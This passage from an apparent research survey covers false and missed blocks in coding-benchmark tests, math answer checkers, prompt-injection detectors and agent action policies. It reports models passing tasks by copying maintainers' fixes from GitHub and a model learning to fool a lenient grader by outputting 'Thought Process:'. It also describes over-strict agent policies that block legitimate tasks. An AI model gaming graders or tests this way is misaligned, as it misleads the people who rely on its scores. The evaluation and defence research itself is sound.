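| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

The three reviews in 2024 had probably removed many unfair tests, given how many the developers flagged, but these 82 tasks got through. A reviewer has to think of a correct fix that a test would reject to see that the test is too narrow. That is hard for someone who has just read the maintainers' fix and doesn't know the project well (OpenAI hadn't required its reviewers to be experts in each project). The engineers in 2026 also had the advantage of knowing that a capable model had struggled with every task they reviewed.

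### Why failed tasks are a biased sample

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for being hard to pass. Unfair tests make tasks hard to pass, so such a sample will contain a larger share of them than the whole benchmark does.

Suppose 100 of 500 tasks have unfair tests. A model fails 80 of those 100, and also fails 50 of the 400 fair tasks because they are difficult. An auditor who looks only at the 130 failures will find that 62% have unfair tests, although the share across all 500 tasks is 20%.

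In the real benchmark, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. The true number is probably higher, because this audit didn't cover the other 362. A model can consistently pass a narrow test if it happens to write its fix the way the maintainers did. If 5% of those 362 tasks had such tests, the total would rise to about 100 tasks, or 20%.

Zhang and colleagues measured the selection effect directly on SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks that developers use to train AI models. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, audited the tests. To count a test as faulty, they had to write a different fix that followed the task, run the tests on it and show that it failed.

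The AI auditors found such a test in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. This is close to the 61.1% that OpenAI's developers flagged in 2024, which suggests that over half of the tasks taken from GitHub without careful screening are unfair in this way. The auditors were probably a little too strict. When two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts, they agreed that only 33 were things a model couldn't have known.

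The best evidence that these tests cause the failures comes from repairing the tasks. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to each task's description and left the tests almost unchanged. The small model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts on 154 repaired tasks, but didn't rise on 92 unchanged tasks. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven.

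### Passing by knowing the maintainers' answer

A model can also pass an unfair test if its training data included the answer. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task's description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

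Narrow tests therefore lower the scores of models that find their own solution and favour models that remember the maintainers' solution. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model that lacked it couldn't score above 83.6%, which is barely above the best score at the time. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

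### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and its designers tried to prevent the pylint problem. Each task includes a written list of requirements and describes any new functions that the tests expect. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, a professional engineer reviewed every problem, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the models' failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its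 recommendation five months after making it.

The audit sorted the faults into four main categories:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the code that the task doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

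Low-coverage tests let incorrect fixes pass, while the other three faults mostly cause tests to reject correct fixes. The engineers noticed low coverage more often than the AI agents did, choosing it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The 445 tasks the filter passed over got less scrutiny, so the 30% figure could be too low. Outsiders would also find it hard to check. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Zhang and colleagues released all their verdicts and the alternative fixes, so anyone who disagrees with a verdict can rerun the tests.

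### How often SWE-Bench Pro wrongly rejected or accepted a patch

OpenAI's audits counted flawed tasks. They don't give the share of correct patches that the tests reject, because a flawed task's tests may still accept some correct patches. Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, tried to count the tests' wrong verdicts. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked an AI judge whether each patch solved the problem.

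VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. VentureBeat's wording suggests that 24% is the false-block rate, meaning the share of correct patches that the tests rejected, but it may instead be the share of all patches that the tests wrongly rejected. In that case, if 60% of the patches were correct, the false-block rate would be 40%.

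Either way, random selection makes this a fairer sample than one made up of failures. But the 900 patches came from only 30 tasks, so one bad test can cause 30 errors. Datacurve also had an obvious interest in the result, and an AI judge can be wrong. Like OpenAI's audit, Datacurve's figures indicate that SWE-Bench Pro had a serious problem with false blocks, but they are too uncertain to establish the exact rate.

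### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

A revised version came out in October. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report reviewing all 731 tasks, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the suspicious ones. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the task doesn't state | 141 | False blocks |
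| Task contradicts the tests | 15 | False blocks |
| Fault in the grading program or its environment | 247 | False blocks |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Missed blocks |
| Task gives away the solution | 22 | Task too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

These 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but they were not necessarily all unfair. Most of the repairs in the third row only changed how the grading program ran the tests, for example by running just the relevant ones instead of the project's whole collection. Unstated requirements and contradictions affected 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark.

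The engineers required each task to state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the maintainers programmed it. One task told models to use the name of a software bundle when no other name was available. Models reported `Sample.app`, as instructed, but the test expected `Sample`. The engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the maintainers happened to write their code, because stating that requirement would have given away the answer.

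They then gave each repaired description to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the maintainers' fix. The engineer wrote a solution from the description alone, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This does check the repair against outside work, but with only one solution, and the hidden tests may still reject another engineer's.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The best score on the old version was 80.3% when OpenAI audited it. The repairs can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Opus 5 is a different model and the engineers had removed many of the tasks that were hardest to pass. But a model could hardly have scored 99.4% if the remaining tests still rejected many correct fixes.

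The revision also blocked a way of passing without solving the task. With internet access, one model had copied the maintainers' fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When the team cut off access to GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of them. A copied fix will pass even the narrowest test because it contains the maintainers' choice of names and wording.

### When a test decides what a model learns

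Developers also use tests like these to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that earned a reward. If the tests reject correct fixes, the model can learn to match the test writers' particular choices.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from pandas, a library for handling data. The task is to add a warning that a feature will be removed, but the issue doesn't give the wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two happened to reproduce the maintainers' sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because they worded it differently. Training on this group would favour the maintainers' phrasing over equally good alternatives.

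To measure the effect of auditing, researchers trained the same small model separately on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three training runs, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two groups' results overlapped on each benchmark alone.

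Some developers drop the tasks that a model never solves, but this didn't produce the same gain. It removes many of the unfair tests, but the model would have learned almost nothing from those tasks anyway. The unfair tests that the model sometimes passes have more effect on what it learns, and they stay in the training set.

The tests also often accepted wrong patches. About 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests on the audited tasks were wrong, counting only those whose errors the researchers could expose by running a program. Adding tests to catch these patches didn't measurably change the model's scores, but the scores might not reveal an improvement because the benchmarks' own tests can also accept wrong patches.

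### Answer checkers for mathematics

Mathematics should be easier to grade, because many problems have a single correct answer. Developers often use a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the model's final answer and compares it with an answer key by fixed rules. But the same answer can take many forms, and the rules miss some of them. For example, a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours", or 90° when the key has 0.5π.

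*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. (Machine-learning papers call the 86% figure recall, because the checkers are meant to detect right answers. For a rule meant to detect bad inputs, the corresponding figure is specificity.) The false-block rate was therefore 14%, and it reached 22% on a harder set of problems. On general science questions, one checker accepted fewer than half of the right answers.

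The checkers also wrongly blocked more answers from stronger models. Stronger models can solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated and so can take more forms. A checker that works well on today's model may therefore do worse on its successor, even if the rules stay the same.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, suggests that small choices in a checker's settings greatly affect which answers it accepts. In one audit, researchers rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms and gave them to four set-ups of widely used checkers. The strictest set-up accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. That figure is a share of rejected answers, so it can't be compared directly with the 14%.

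An obvious remedy is to let a language model do the grading, since it can recognise that 180 minutes is three hours. But model-based graders often accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a standard set of problems, one study in the survey compared the two kinds of checker:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

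The language model was worse on both counts here, but this isn't true of every model-based grader. Another in the survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

Missed blocks are especially dangerous in training, because a model can learn to cause them. Some graders approve an answer that contains only a colon or a phrase that usually comes before a solution. When researchers trained a model against one such grader, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:".

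Huang and colleagues got better results by combining the two methods. The rule-based checker graded first, and a language model regraded only the answers it had rejected. A model trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained with rules alone. They then trained a grader for the second step. It was more accurate than the original grader on a fixed set of answers, but the model in training learned to fool it, and the best average score fell to 55.6%.

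## Prompt-injection detectors on harmless text from other sources

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model may follow them as if they came from its user, for example by forwarding private files. Developers therefore often put a detector in front of the model. This smaller program scores each text between 0 and 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold, often 0.5. Blocked text usually doesn't reach the model at all.

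Most prompt-injection detectors learn their criteria from examples, as the model-based graders for mathematics do, rather than following a written rule like a programmer's ten-digit rule. The examples are texts labelled as attacks or as harmless, so what a detector accepts as harmless can depend on who wrote them.

### Blocking text because of single words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured a similar problem in chatbots first, using 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6.4%. Llama 2 did worst on questions that used violent words in a safe setting, such as a video game, fully refusing 24 of 25. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it answered even the most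 unsafe ones.

Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react too strongly to particular words. The system prompt that Meta supplied with Llama 2 also caused some of its refusals. Without it, full refusals fell to 14%, and Meta dropped it after an early version of the study and other criticism appeared.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject, a comparable test for detectors. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests to find 113 "trigger words" that are more typical of attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 texts, each containing one to three of these words, and people checked that the texts were harmless. All four open detectors in the study wrongly blocked more than 40% of them. One detector, ProtectAI v2, blocked a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, mostly because of the word "ignore".

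To fix this, Li and Liu trained their own detector and gave it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word it flagged was a false trigger. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these words, then retrained the detector with those texts. The new detector, InjecGuard, averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject. InjecGuard hadn't trained on NotInject, but NotInject still wasn't much of an outside test, because the same model had written both the test and the extra training texts, apparently from the same instructions.

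### A high score and a third of outside text blocked

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on harmless text from two kinds of source. They collected 35,000 texts, just over half of them attacks, and divided them into a training set, a set for choosing thresholds and a held-out test set. Five more sets each test a particular difficulty:

| Test set | Texts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
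| Harmless text about security | 1,472 | False blocks |
| Disguised attacks | 405 | Missed attacks |
| Six types of attack, in similar numbers | 2,297 | Whether some types are harder to catch |
| Medical, legal, financial and computer-code text | 2,000 | Both errors in specialist fields |
| Texts in a changed format | 1,998 | Both errors when the layout changes |

The harmless security set matters most here. The researchers' own project supplied 600 of its texts, produced under fixed guidelines on themes such as security education and technical documentation. The other 872 came from three public collections of chats and instructions. A topic filter selected these for mentioning security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models, whether or not any detector had flagged them. A typical text might ask for help writing developer instructions that resist attacks.

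Some of the outside texts could be attacks, since people try to trick chatbots. To check, one of the researchers reread 200 texts from the whole set and confirmed 197 as harmless. A second reader, who hadn't seen the first verdicts, agreed in 199 of the 200 cases. Both readers belonged to the project, but mislabeled texts would have to be far more common than this to explain the results.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors. One uses the frequencies of words and word pairs (TF-IDF with logistic regression), and the other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, are small language models. Shire and Kim also tested four ready-made programs. ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI are injection detectors, while Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 are broader safety classifiers.

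Their main score on the held-out test is F1, which combines precision with recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. The table gives results for the three detectors they trained. The first three columns of figures use a threshold of 0.5. The neural models' figures are averages over five training runs.

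| Detector | F1, held-out test | Outside harmless text blocked | Project's own harmless text blocked | Lowest outside rate with F1 of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 22.6% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 27.7% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 24.1% |

DeBERTa wrongly blocked only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the held-out test, but almost a third of those from other sources. F1 can be high despite this because the held-out test contains few texts like those from other sources, and because false blocks lower F1 only modestly when attacks are common. If DeBERTa had wrongly blocked harmless texts at the same high rate in the held-out test, its F1 would still have been about 0.87.

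Even a crude list of suspicious phrases blocked 23% of the harmless security texts, although it blocked nothing harmless in the held-out test and caught only 3.5% of the attacks there. So people who discuss attacks use much of the same vocabulary as attackers, and simple detectors can confuse the two just as neural networks can.

### Why no threshold met both targets

Shire and Kim also tried thresholds from 0 to 1, not just 0.5, looking for an F1 of at least 0.95 with no more than 10% of the outside harmless text blocked. None of the three detectors they trained met both conditions at any threshold. The lowest blocking rates, in the last column above, were more than twice the 10% limit, though the best single training run reached 12.3%. These figures overstate the detectors' performance because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test results.

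Raising the threshold lets more harmless texts through, but also more attacks. This works well if the wrongly blocked texts score just above the threshold. But in one training run, DeBERTa scored 63% of the harmless security texts at 0.1 or less and 32% at 0.9 or more, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would change the verdict on only about 5% of them. To let most of the 32% through, a developer would have to raise the threshold into the range where attacks score, and the detector would then miss too many attacks.

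Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either. It can make a score of 0.9 a more accurate estimate of the probability of an attack, but it leaves the texts in the same order. If a harmless text ranks above many attacks, no threshold can catch those attacks without also flagging the harmless text.

### Training on more harmless examples

The natural remedy is to train the detector on more harmless texts about security. Shire and Kim added 419 curated examples that did not appear in the test to the training data and retrained the two neural detectors.

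| Harmless text blocked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, project's own text | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, outside text | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, project's own text | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, outside text | 46.1% | 39.0% |

After retraining, DeBERTa blocked fewer than one of the project's 600 harmless texts on average, but still blocked about 270 of the 872 from outside. DistilBERT's improvement on outside texts varied too much between training runs to be reliable. Testing only on the project's own texts would have made the problem look nearly solved. The combined rate is also misleading, because the share of all harmless texts that DeBERTa blocked fell from 38% to 18% almost entirely through improvement on the project's own texts.

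More examples of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. The researchers repeated the training with 100, 200, 300 and 419 examples, and the rate on outside text showed no clear trend.

The detectors may have learned from the extra examples to recognise a style of writing that the curated training texts shared with the project's test texts. This is only a plausible explanation, because Shire and Kim didn't examine the neural detectors' internal workings. They found that DeBERTa, before the extra training, blocked 59% of outside texts with an instruction-like form, such as asking the model to act as somebody, and 25% of the rest. The source still made a difference after they allowed for this form. DeBERTa blocked 37% of texts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations that contributed no harmless training examples. It blocked 18% and 5% of texts from the other two collections,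 which had contributed some harmless examples in paraphrase.

The paraphrasing might be part of the problem. GPT-4o-mini reworded all the harmless training texts taken from public collections, but many of the attacks seem to have kept their original wording. A detector could therefore partly learn to treat unpolished writing as suspicious. Nobody has tested this, but training a detector on the original texts would be an easy way to check.

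Shire and Kim deliberately chose texts likely to cause false blocks, so, as they point out, the 31% doesn't estimate how often a detector blocks harmless text in everyday use. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless inputs resemble the outside texts and the rest resemble the held-out ones. DeBERTa would then block about 1.8% of harmless inputs, but people writing about security would be 25 times as likely as others to get a false block. The tests also cover only single messages in English, and the researchers didn't try the most promising repair, training on harmless texts like those from the public collections.

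### The same detector on seven kinds of harmless text

Among the ready-made detectors, DeBERTa-PI blocked about four fifths of the harmless security texts from each source. ProtectAI v2 blocked 41% of the project's own texts but only 8.3% of the outside ones. The project had written its texts to be difficult, and they were easy only for detectors trained on similar texts. ProtectAI v2 met the 10% target for outside text, but its F1 was only 0.90.

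Another study suggests that its good result on outside text doesn't extend to every source. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the text that an AI agent receives from its tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. (This is a different Liu from Li's co-author.) To make sure the outputs were harmless, Liu ran the correct steps for each task in two simulated environments that contained no attacks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline.

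| Harmless text | Share blocked by ProtectAI v2 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% | Liu |
| Business emails | 1.2% | Liu |
| Security texts from public collections | 8.3% | Shire and Kim |
| Tool outputs, AgentDojo | 30.1% | Liu |
| NotInject | Over 40% | Li and Liu |
| Security texts written for PIDS-Bench | 41.0% | Shire and Kim |
| Tool outputs, τ-bench | 66.9% | Liu |

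A developer who tested this detector on emails would expect it to wrongly block about one text in 80, but it would wrongly block two out of three customer-service records.

InjecGuard's fix for trigger words didn't work on tool outputs either. PIGuard, a later release that gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every text Liu tried, blocked 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. It would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because an agent often needs several outputs to finish a task and one false block can stop it. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a bank's message that read "Password updated."

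Part of the problem was the format. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-block rate fell from 20% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Field names depend on the program that produced the record, and removing them didn't change the harmless content.

Some detectors did much better. One from Horizon-Labs, trained on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, blocked none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench. With its threshold set for a 1% false-block rate, it caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu searched the detector's public training sources and found no attack text from either benchmark. At the same false-block rate, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and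 code, had supplied some of PIGuard's training data.

This suggests that a detector can work on new text if its training examples have a similar form, which is encouraging for the repair that Shire and Kim did not try. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the detectors also differ in size, age and design. Both environments are also simulations, and real tool outputs are messier.

A test on new sources has to leave whole sources out of the training data. Of the 17 datasets used in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A detector trained on all of them could score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. The study therefore holds out one dataset at a time, and Liu reports that this lowers scores.

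### Guards that pass NotInject

Several newer guards block few or none of the 339 texts in NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and compares how well it can restore them when it assumes the text is safe and when it assumes it is unsafe. Every word then contributes to the verdict, so one alarming word should matter less. LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma blocked none of the texts, Llama Guard 3 blocked one, and WildGuard and Qwen3Guard blocked five each. IBM's Granite Guardian blocked 20, and its rate rose from 2% of texts with one trigger word to 11% of those with three.

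However, these programs are general content guards that screen for things like violence and hate speech, so they are less likely to flag the word "ignore" than a detector trained on injections. Lek and colleagues don't report how many injections the guards would catch, and a guard that didn't check for injections at all would also get a perfect score on NotInject. In PIDS-Bench, the two broader classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, caught only 37% and 42% of attacks.

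A good NotInject score also does not reliably predict how often a detector will block other harmless text. Llama Guard 3 blocked 0.3% of NotInject, but the smaller version that Shire and Kim tested blocked 24% of their outside texts. LLaDA-Guard blocked 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which include questions such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard blocked 1.5% of NotInject and 23% of PHTest.

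Changes meant to catch more attacks can undo progress even on NotInject by making a detector block more harmless text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a rule-based detector that blocked three of NotInject's 339 texts. After its developers added a check that treats words with similar meanings as equivalent, it blocked 13. It could then block a harmless request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration, because "show" and "instructions" together resembled an attempt to extract a model's hidden instructions.

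The new guards show that trigger words don't have to cause false blocks. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the NotInject texts around a fixed list of words, and the set has been public since 2024, so developers can tune their guards to it. A guard's score on this set can't replace a test on the text the guard will receive in use.

### Dialect and second-language writing

Besides topic and format, the writer's dialect may affect whether a detector flags harmless text, although the evidence comes from toxicity filters, which look for abusive language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Some of this bias came from the people who labelled the examples. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its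 likely dialect.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 language models rated texts in African American Vernacular English as more toxic than texts in Standard American English. Adjusting the threshold may not close such a gap. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that one toxicity filter flagged one dialect group more often than another at every threshold, even when both groups said the same thing.

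Injection detectors could develop a similar bias, since they also learn from examples that people chose and labelled. But none of these studies tested a detector, and the PIDS-Bench results don't separate writers by dialect or first language. A non-native speaker who leaves out "please" and "could you" might write more blunt commands, and DeBERTa blocked instruction-like texts more than twice as often as other texts. That is a reason to test detectors for this bias, which is still only a guess.

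## Action policies for AI agents moved to new tasks

An action policy is a set of rules that a program applies to each of an AI agent's tool calls before the call runs. Tool calls are the structured commands through which the agent acts, such as an instruction to cancel a particular reservation or pay a particular account. A text detector instead checks what the agent reads. Action policies can stop nearly every attack in a test, but in one experiment, replacing a policy built for the test tasks with one built for other tasks cut the share of test tasks that an agent finished from 60% to 10%.

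### Checking a call before it runs

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a system called FORGE that checks calls in this way. One of its rules for an airline's booking agent says, in plain words:

> Deny a booking that includes checked bags if the customer hasn't asked for bags.

When the agent proposes a booking, FORGE holds the call and collects facts about it. The number of bags is in the call, while other facts come from earlier in the session, such as what the customer wrote and which records the agent has read. If a rule denies the call, FORGE blocks the booking and returns the reason to the agent so that it can try again without the bags.

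A program can read the number of bags directly, but it has to recognise a customer's request for bags, which is written in ordinary language. If it looked only for words like "bag" and "luggage", it would block the booking of a customer who wrote "I'm bringing my skis". Palumbo and colleagues guarantee only that no denied action runs, provided every action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are accurate. They treat the correctness of the policy as a separate problem.

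High scores on a developer's own scenarios don't show that safety rules will work on tasks from another team or tool. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares three ways of enforcing rules on agents, and each gave the right verdict in all 20 scenarios. Its developers designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they caution that the result shows only that the programs match the specification.

### A policy drafted by a model and checked by a solver

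Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, try to make policy writing faster and safer. (This is a different team from the one that audited coding tasks.) OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of legitimate tasks and records of attacks. It then revises them over ten rounds, using reports of attacks that got through and legitimate tasks that failed. People review the revised rules before the developers freeze them.

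In each round a solver, a program that searches for logical counterexamples, checks the draft against fixed security requirements. It looks for a situation *r* and a verdict *v* that meet three conditions:

*r* is possible, and the policy gives verdict *v* in *r*, and this verdict breaks a requirement

If no such pair exists, the requirement holds in every situation that the policy can describe. The solver can therefore prove that certain missed blocks won't occur, but it can't rule out false blocks. For example, a policy that denies every call satisfies the requirement "never send data to an address that came from an injected instruction". Only the examples of legitimate tasks can reveal false blocks.

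While the agent runs, a language model fills in a few facts, such as whether an email address came from the user or from a web page. Ordinary software then applies the rules. One layer of rules limits each task to the tools and resources it appears to need.

### The same policies on another benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built one policy for AgentDojo, one of the simulated environments that Liu used to test detectors. They built another for AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. They tested each policy on both benchmarks, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent.

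| Benchmark | Policy | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Built for AgentDyn | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Built for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Built for AgentDojo | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Built for AgentDyn | 22.4% | 30.2% | 0% |

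On AgentDyn, the agent finished 46 of the 60 tasks without a policy, 36 with the home policy and 6 with the imported one. The figure for the home policy may be a little high, because the percentages are consistent with a test on all 60 tasks, and some of those had probably also helped to shape the policy.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way, whereas all of AgentDyn's tasks do. AgentDyn's tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. A policy built on AgentDojo will have been developed on few legitimate tasks in which the agent acts on text from a web page.

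AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5. If a policy had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking each legitimate call, and the agent never recovered from a block, it would complete about 69% of AgentDojo's average-length tasks but only 47% of AgentDyn's. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the policy built on the harder benchmark also did badly on the easier one.

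The number of rules doesn't explain the losses. The policy for AgentDojo had 11 rules and the one for AgentDyn had 16, with eight in common, and the shorter list caused the larger loss. Zhang and colleagues say that the policies default to refusing unfamiliar tasks. The most likely source of these refusals is the layer that limits each task to the tools it needs, since its developers worked out those needs from examples of legitimate tasks. This is a guess, because nobody has published a count of blocks by rule.

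Some rules seem specific to one benchmark. One of AgentDyn's rules stops the agent from reading a bank balance before it pays a bill, unless the user's task calls for a balance check. This may be sensible against AgentDyn's attacks, but in other settings a careful assistant might first check that there is enough money.

Rival systems had similar trouble. With Progent, which restricts an agent's access to tools, the same model finished 81.6% of AgentDojo's tasks but only 21.7% of AgentDyn's. With DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against an initial plan, it finished 79.6% and 30.0%. Li and colleagues also found that defences with good results on AgentDojo greatly reduced task completion on AgentDyn. Two of the text detectors reduced it almost to zero.

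### What the strictness bought

No attack succeeded under either imported policy, but only two had succeeded under the home policies. On AgentDyn, about 24 of the 280 attack cases succeeded with no policy and two with the home policy. The imported policy stopped those two but made the agent fail another 30 of the 60 unattacked tasks. On AgentDojo, the home policy had already stopped every attack, so the imported policy added no protection, and the agent failed another 26 of 49 tasks.

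These figures come from runs that all contained an attack. If attackers targeted only 1% of 10,000 tasks, about nine attacks would succeed without a policy. AgentDyn's home policy would stop about eight of them, but the agent would complete roughly 1,700 fewer tasks than it would with no policy. The imported policy would stop all nine, but the agent would complete about 6,700 fewer. The home policy might be worth using if an attack could empty a company's bank account, but it is hard to think of a business that would give up 5,000 more tasks to stop less than one more attack.

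The attack figures also can't show which policy is better. In a further test on AgentDyn, Zhang and colleagues had three language models write policies from the same data, without human review. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded under any policy, but the agent completed 53% of tasks under one and 32% and 28% under the other two. Halving the data for the model that wrote the best policy lowered completion only from 53% to 50%.

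### One airline policy translated ten times

Most companies already have written policies, so another approach is to translate those into rules. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with the airline policy from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A language model turned the same text into formal rules ten times, five times with an earlier version of the method and five with the final one. The method included several safeguards:

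1. The model splits the policy into numbered requirements, and every rule has to cite one. A program checks that no requirement lacks a rule and no rule lacks a requirement.
2. A model that can't see the original text describes each rule in ordinary language. If the description differs from the requirement, something may have gone wrong in translation.
3. The developers let the agent work on ten airline tasks without enforcement and record every call that the policy would have to judge.
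4. A model acting as judge reads the original policy and labels each recorded call as allowed or forbidden. The developers revise the rules until they match the labels, apart from labels that they decide are wrong.

All ten translations passed. Palumbo and colleagues then enforced each one on three new tasks, with five attempts at each task. The agent completed all 15 attempts under only three of the ten translations, and about half under the worst. It completed all 15 under a policy the researchers had written by hand.

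The researchers traced the failures of the final five translations. Seven of the eight failed attempts were on the same task, and in each of them the rules blocked a cancellation because of a condition that the translator had added. Some rules demanded that the customer's latest message confirm the cancellation. Others demanded an accepted reason, such as illness or bad weather. The airline does ask for a reason, but only from customers who rely on travel insurance:

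original: business class, or booked within 24 hours, or flight cancelled by the airline, or (insured and accepted reason)

translation: accepted reason, and one of the above

A business-class passenger who had changed their mind could cancel under the original policy but not under the translation. The hand-written rules also didn't match the customer's wording of the reason in this task, but this did no harm because those rules allowed other ways to qualify.

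The safeguards missed the mistake because the ten recorded tasks contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge labelled all three as violations. A rule against every cancellation would have matched the judge's labels each time. One legitimate cancellation in the recordings could have exposed the added requirement for a reason. The same model also did both the translating and the judging, so a misreading repeated in both steps would have gone unnoticed.

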